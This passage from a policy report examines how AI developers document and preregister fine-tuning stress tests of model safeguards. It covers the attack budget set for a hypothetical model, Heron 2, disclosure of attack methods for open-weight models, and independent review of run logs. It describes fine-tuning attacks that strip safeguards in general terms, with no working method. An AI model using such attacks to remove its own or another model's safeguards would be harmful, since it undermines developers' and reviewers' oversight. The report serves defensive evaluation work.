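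Closed models have better documentation, but it mostly covers kinds of effort other than fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight companies covers models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google reported splitting its time on one set of research tasks into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in each case. OpenAI reported allowing 12 attempts at some cybersecurity tasks. It also mentioned custom training, but didn't say which evaluations used it. The comparison lists no fine-tuning budget for any of the eight companies.

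The five companies marked "Not Mentioned" were Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. In a separate comparison by the Future of Life Institute, only Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai of the eight companies had published the weights of their leading models. Outsiders therefore knew least about elicitation for the models that attackers could modify most freely. Seven of the eight had published weights for at least one model, and the institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of them.

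Companies' general policies don't supply the missing information. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft's framework 75% for matching its elicitation to attackers' efforts, a high score for their study, but suggested that it could specify the compute used for fine-tuning. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers found only one measurement with exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

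Some of the missing information would fit in a sentence or two. For example, SecureBio states that it tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI using two pre-release versions, which it had from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the biological content filter switched off. These details cover the version, the access and the time available.

### Committing to a budget in advance

Preregistration means writing down the plan for a study before seeing the results. In most sciences, it discourages researchers from searching through their data until they find an effect. A developer that wants its model to pass is instead tempted to search too little, stop early or raise the threshold once it knows the score.

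The registered budget should therefore be a minimum. Testers should be free to add attacks, but they should have to explain any they drop. They can't describe an adaptive attack in advance, but they can reserve steps and working days for it. The company testing Heron 2 could have registered its threshold and its 40,000 steps, including the 8,000 set aside for the adaptive attack.

Plans often need to change, and a good record shows when they did. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of when AI agents stop looking for evidence, kept its plan and amendments in a document that the researchers could add to but not rewrite. They completed each amendment before the runs it governed. They even listed a result recorded in the wrong file as a deviation.

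The record should also include work done before the official test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried beforehand, since someone who tried fifteen may have kept the one that gave the expected result. A developer could likewise try several attacks informally, find that one works, and register only the others.

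*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes a protocol for auditing AI research agents in which every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed error allowance, even if nobody finishes it. A similar rule for stress tests would stop a developer from abandoning a campaign that was going badly and registering a new one. Crashed runs would still appear in the record.

Someone outside the company needs a copy of the plan. OpenAI registered its gpt-oss thresholds internally, so outsiders could not check them. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say whether they registered their criteria publicly or with a credible third party. For fine-tuning tests, sharing the plan privately helps keep the list of attacks from the people building the safeguard, who could otherwise prepare for them.

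The tools for preregistration are still immature. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system that collects published evaluation results, is meant to link to preregistrations once a suitable registry exists. Until then, a dated document held by a government institute would do.

### How much to publish

Developers have a good reason to withhold working attack code, dangerous training data and the settings that worked best. But outsiders can correct mistakes only if they can see enough of the work to check it. Qi and colleagues, for example, could recheck Representation Noising because its creators had shared their model and code.

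Most entries in the list for Heron 2 are totals, which are of little use to an attacker. Someone who learns that a failed campaign took 136 GPU-hours still doesn't know how to succeed. There is more reason for secrecy after a successful attack, because even a short description may reveal which method to copy. In that case the developer can publish the score and the total effort but withhold the method. A low figure for effort might encourage people to try, but it is also what the public most needs to know, and attackers can easily discover it once they have the weights.

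Software companies face a similar problem with security flaws. Researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish the details after the company has fixed it. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. It suits closed models because the developer can update them for everyone. If the weights are public, there may never be a safe time to publish the attack method.

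Developers can show an independent reviewer details that are too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give such details to a body such as a government AI institute and print that body's statement in the model report. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly suggests giving outside reviewers the full justification for a safeguard and publishing a version with the sensitive parts removed.

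Outside auditors, including METR, checked the results, scoring rules and judges' notes from Amazon's tests of its model Nova Premier. Such a check can catch scoring errors, but a reviewer of a fine-tuning attack also needs the logs of every run, including the failures, to judge whether the attack was any good.

The reviewer should ideally repeat part of the attack as well. Rerunning the longest attack on Heron 2 with the data in a new order would cost about $80 in computing. The contract should let the developer remove dangerous technical details from the reviewer's statement, but not criticism. For Heron 2, that statement might read:

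We received the test plan before the first run and the logs of all 64 runs afterwards. The steps, data and staff time match the published figures. We repeated the longest run twice, and the scores were 41% and 44%. We think the company should also have tried reinforcement learning.
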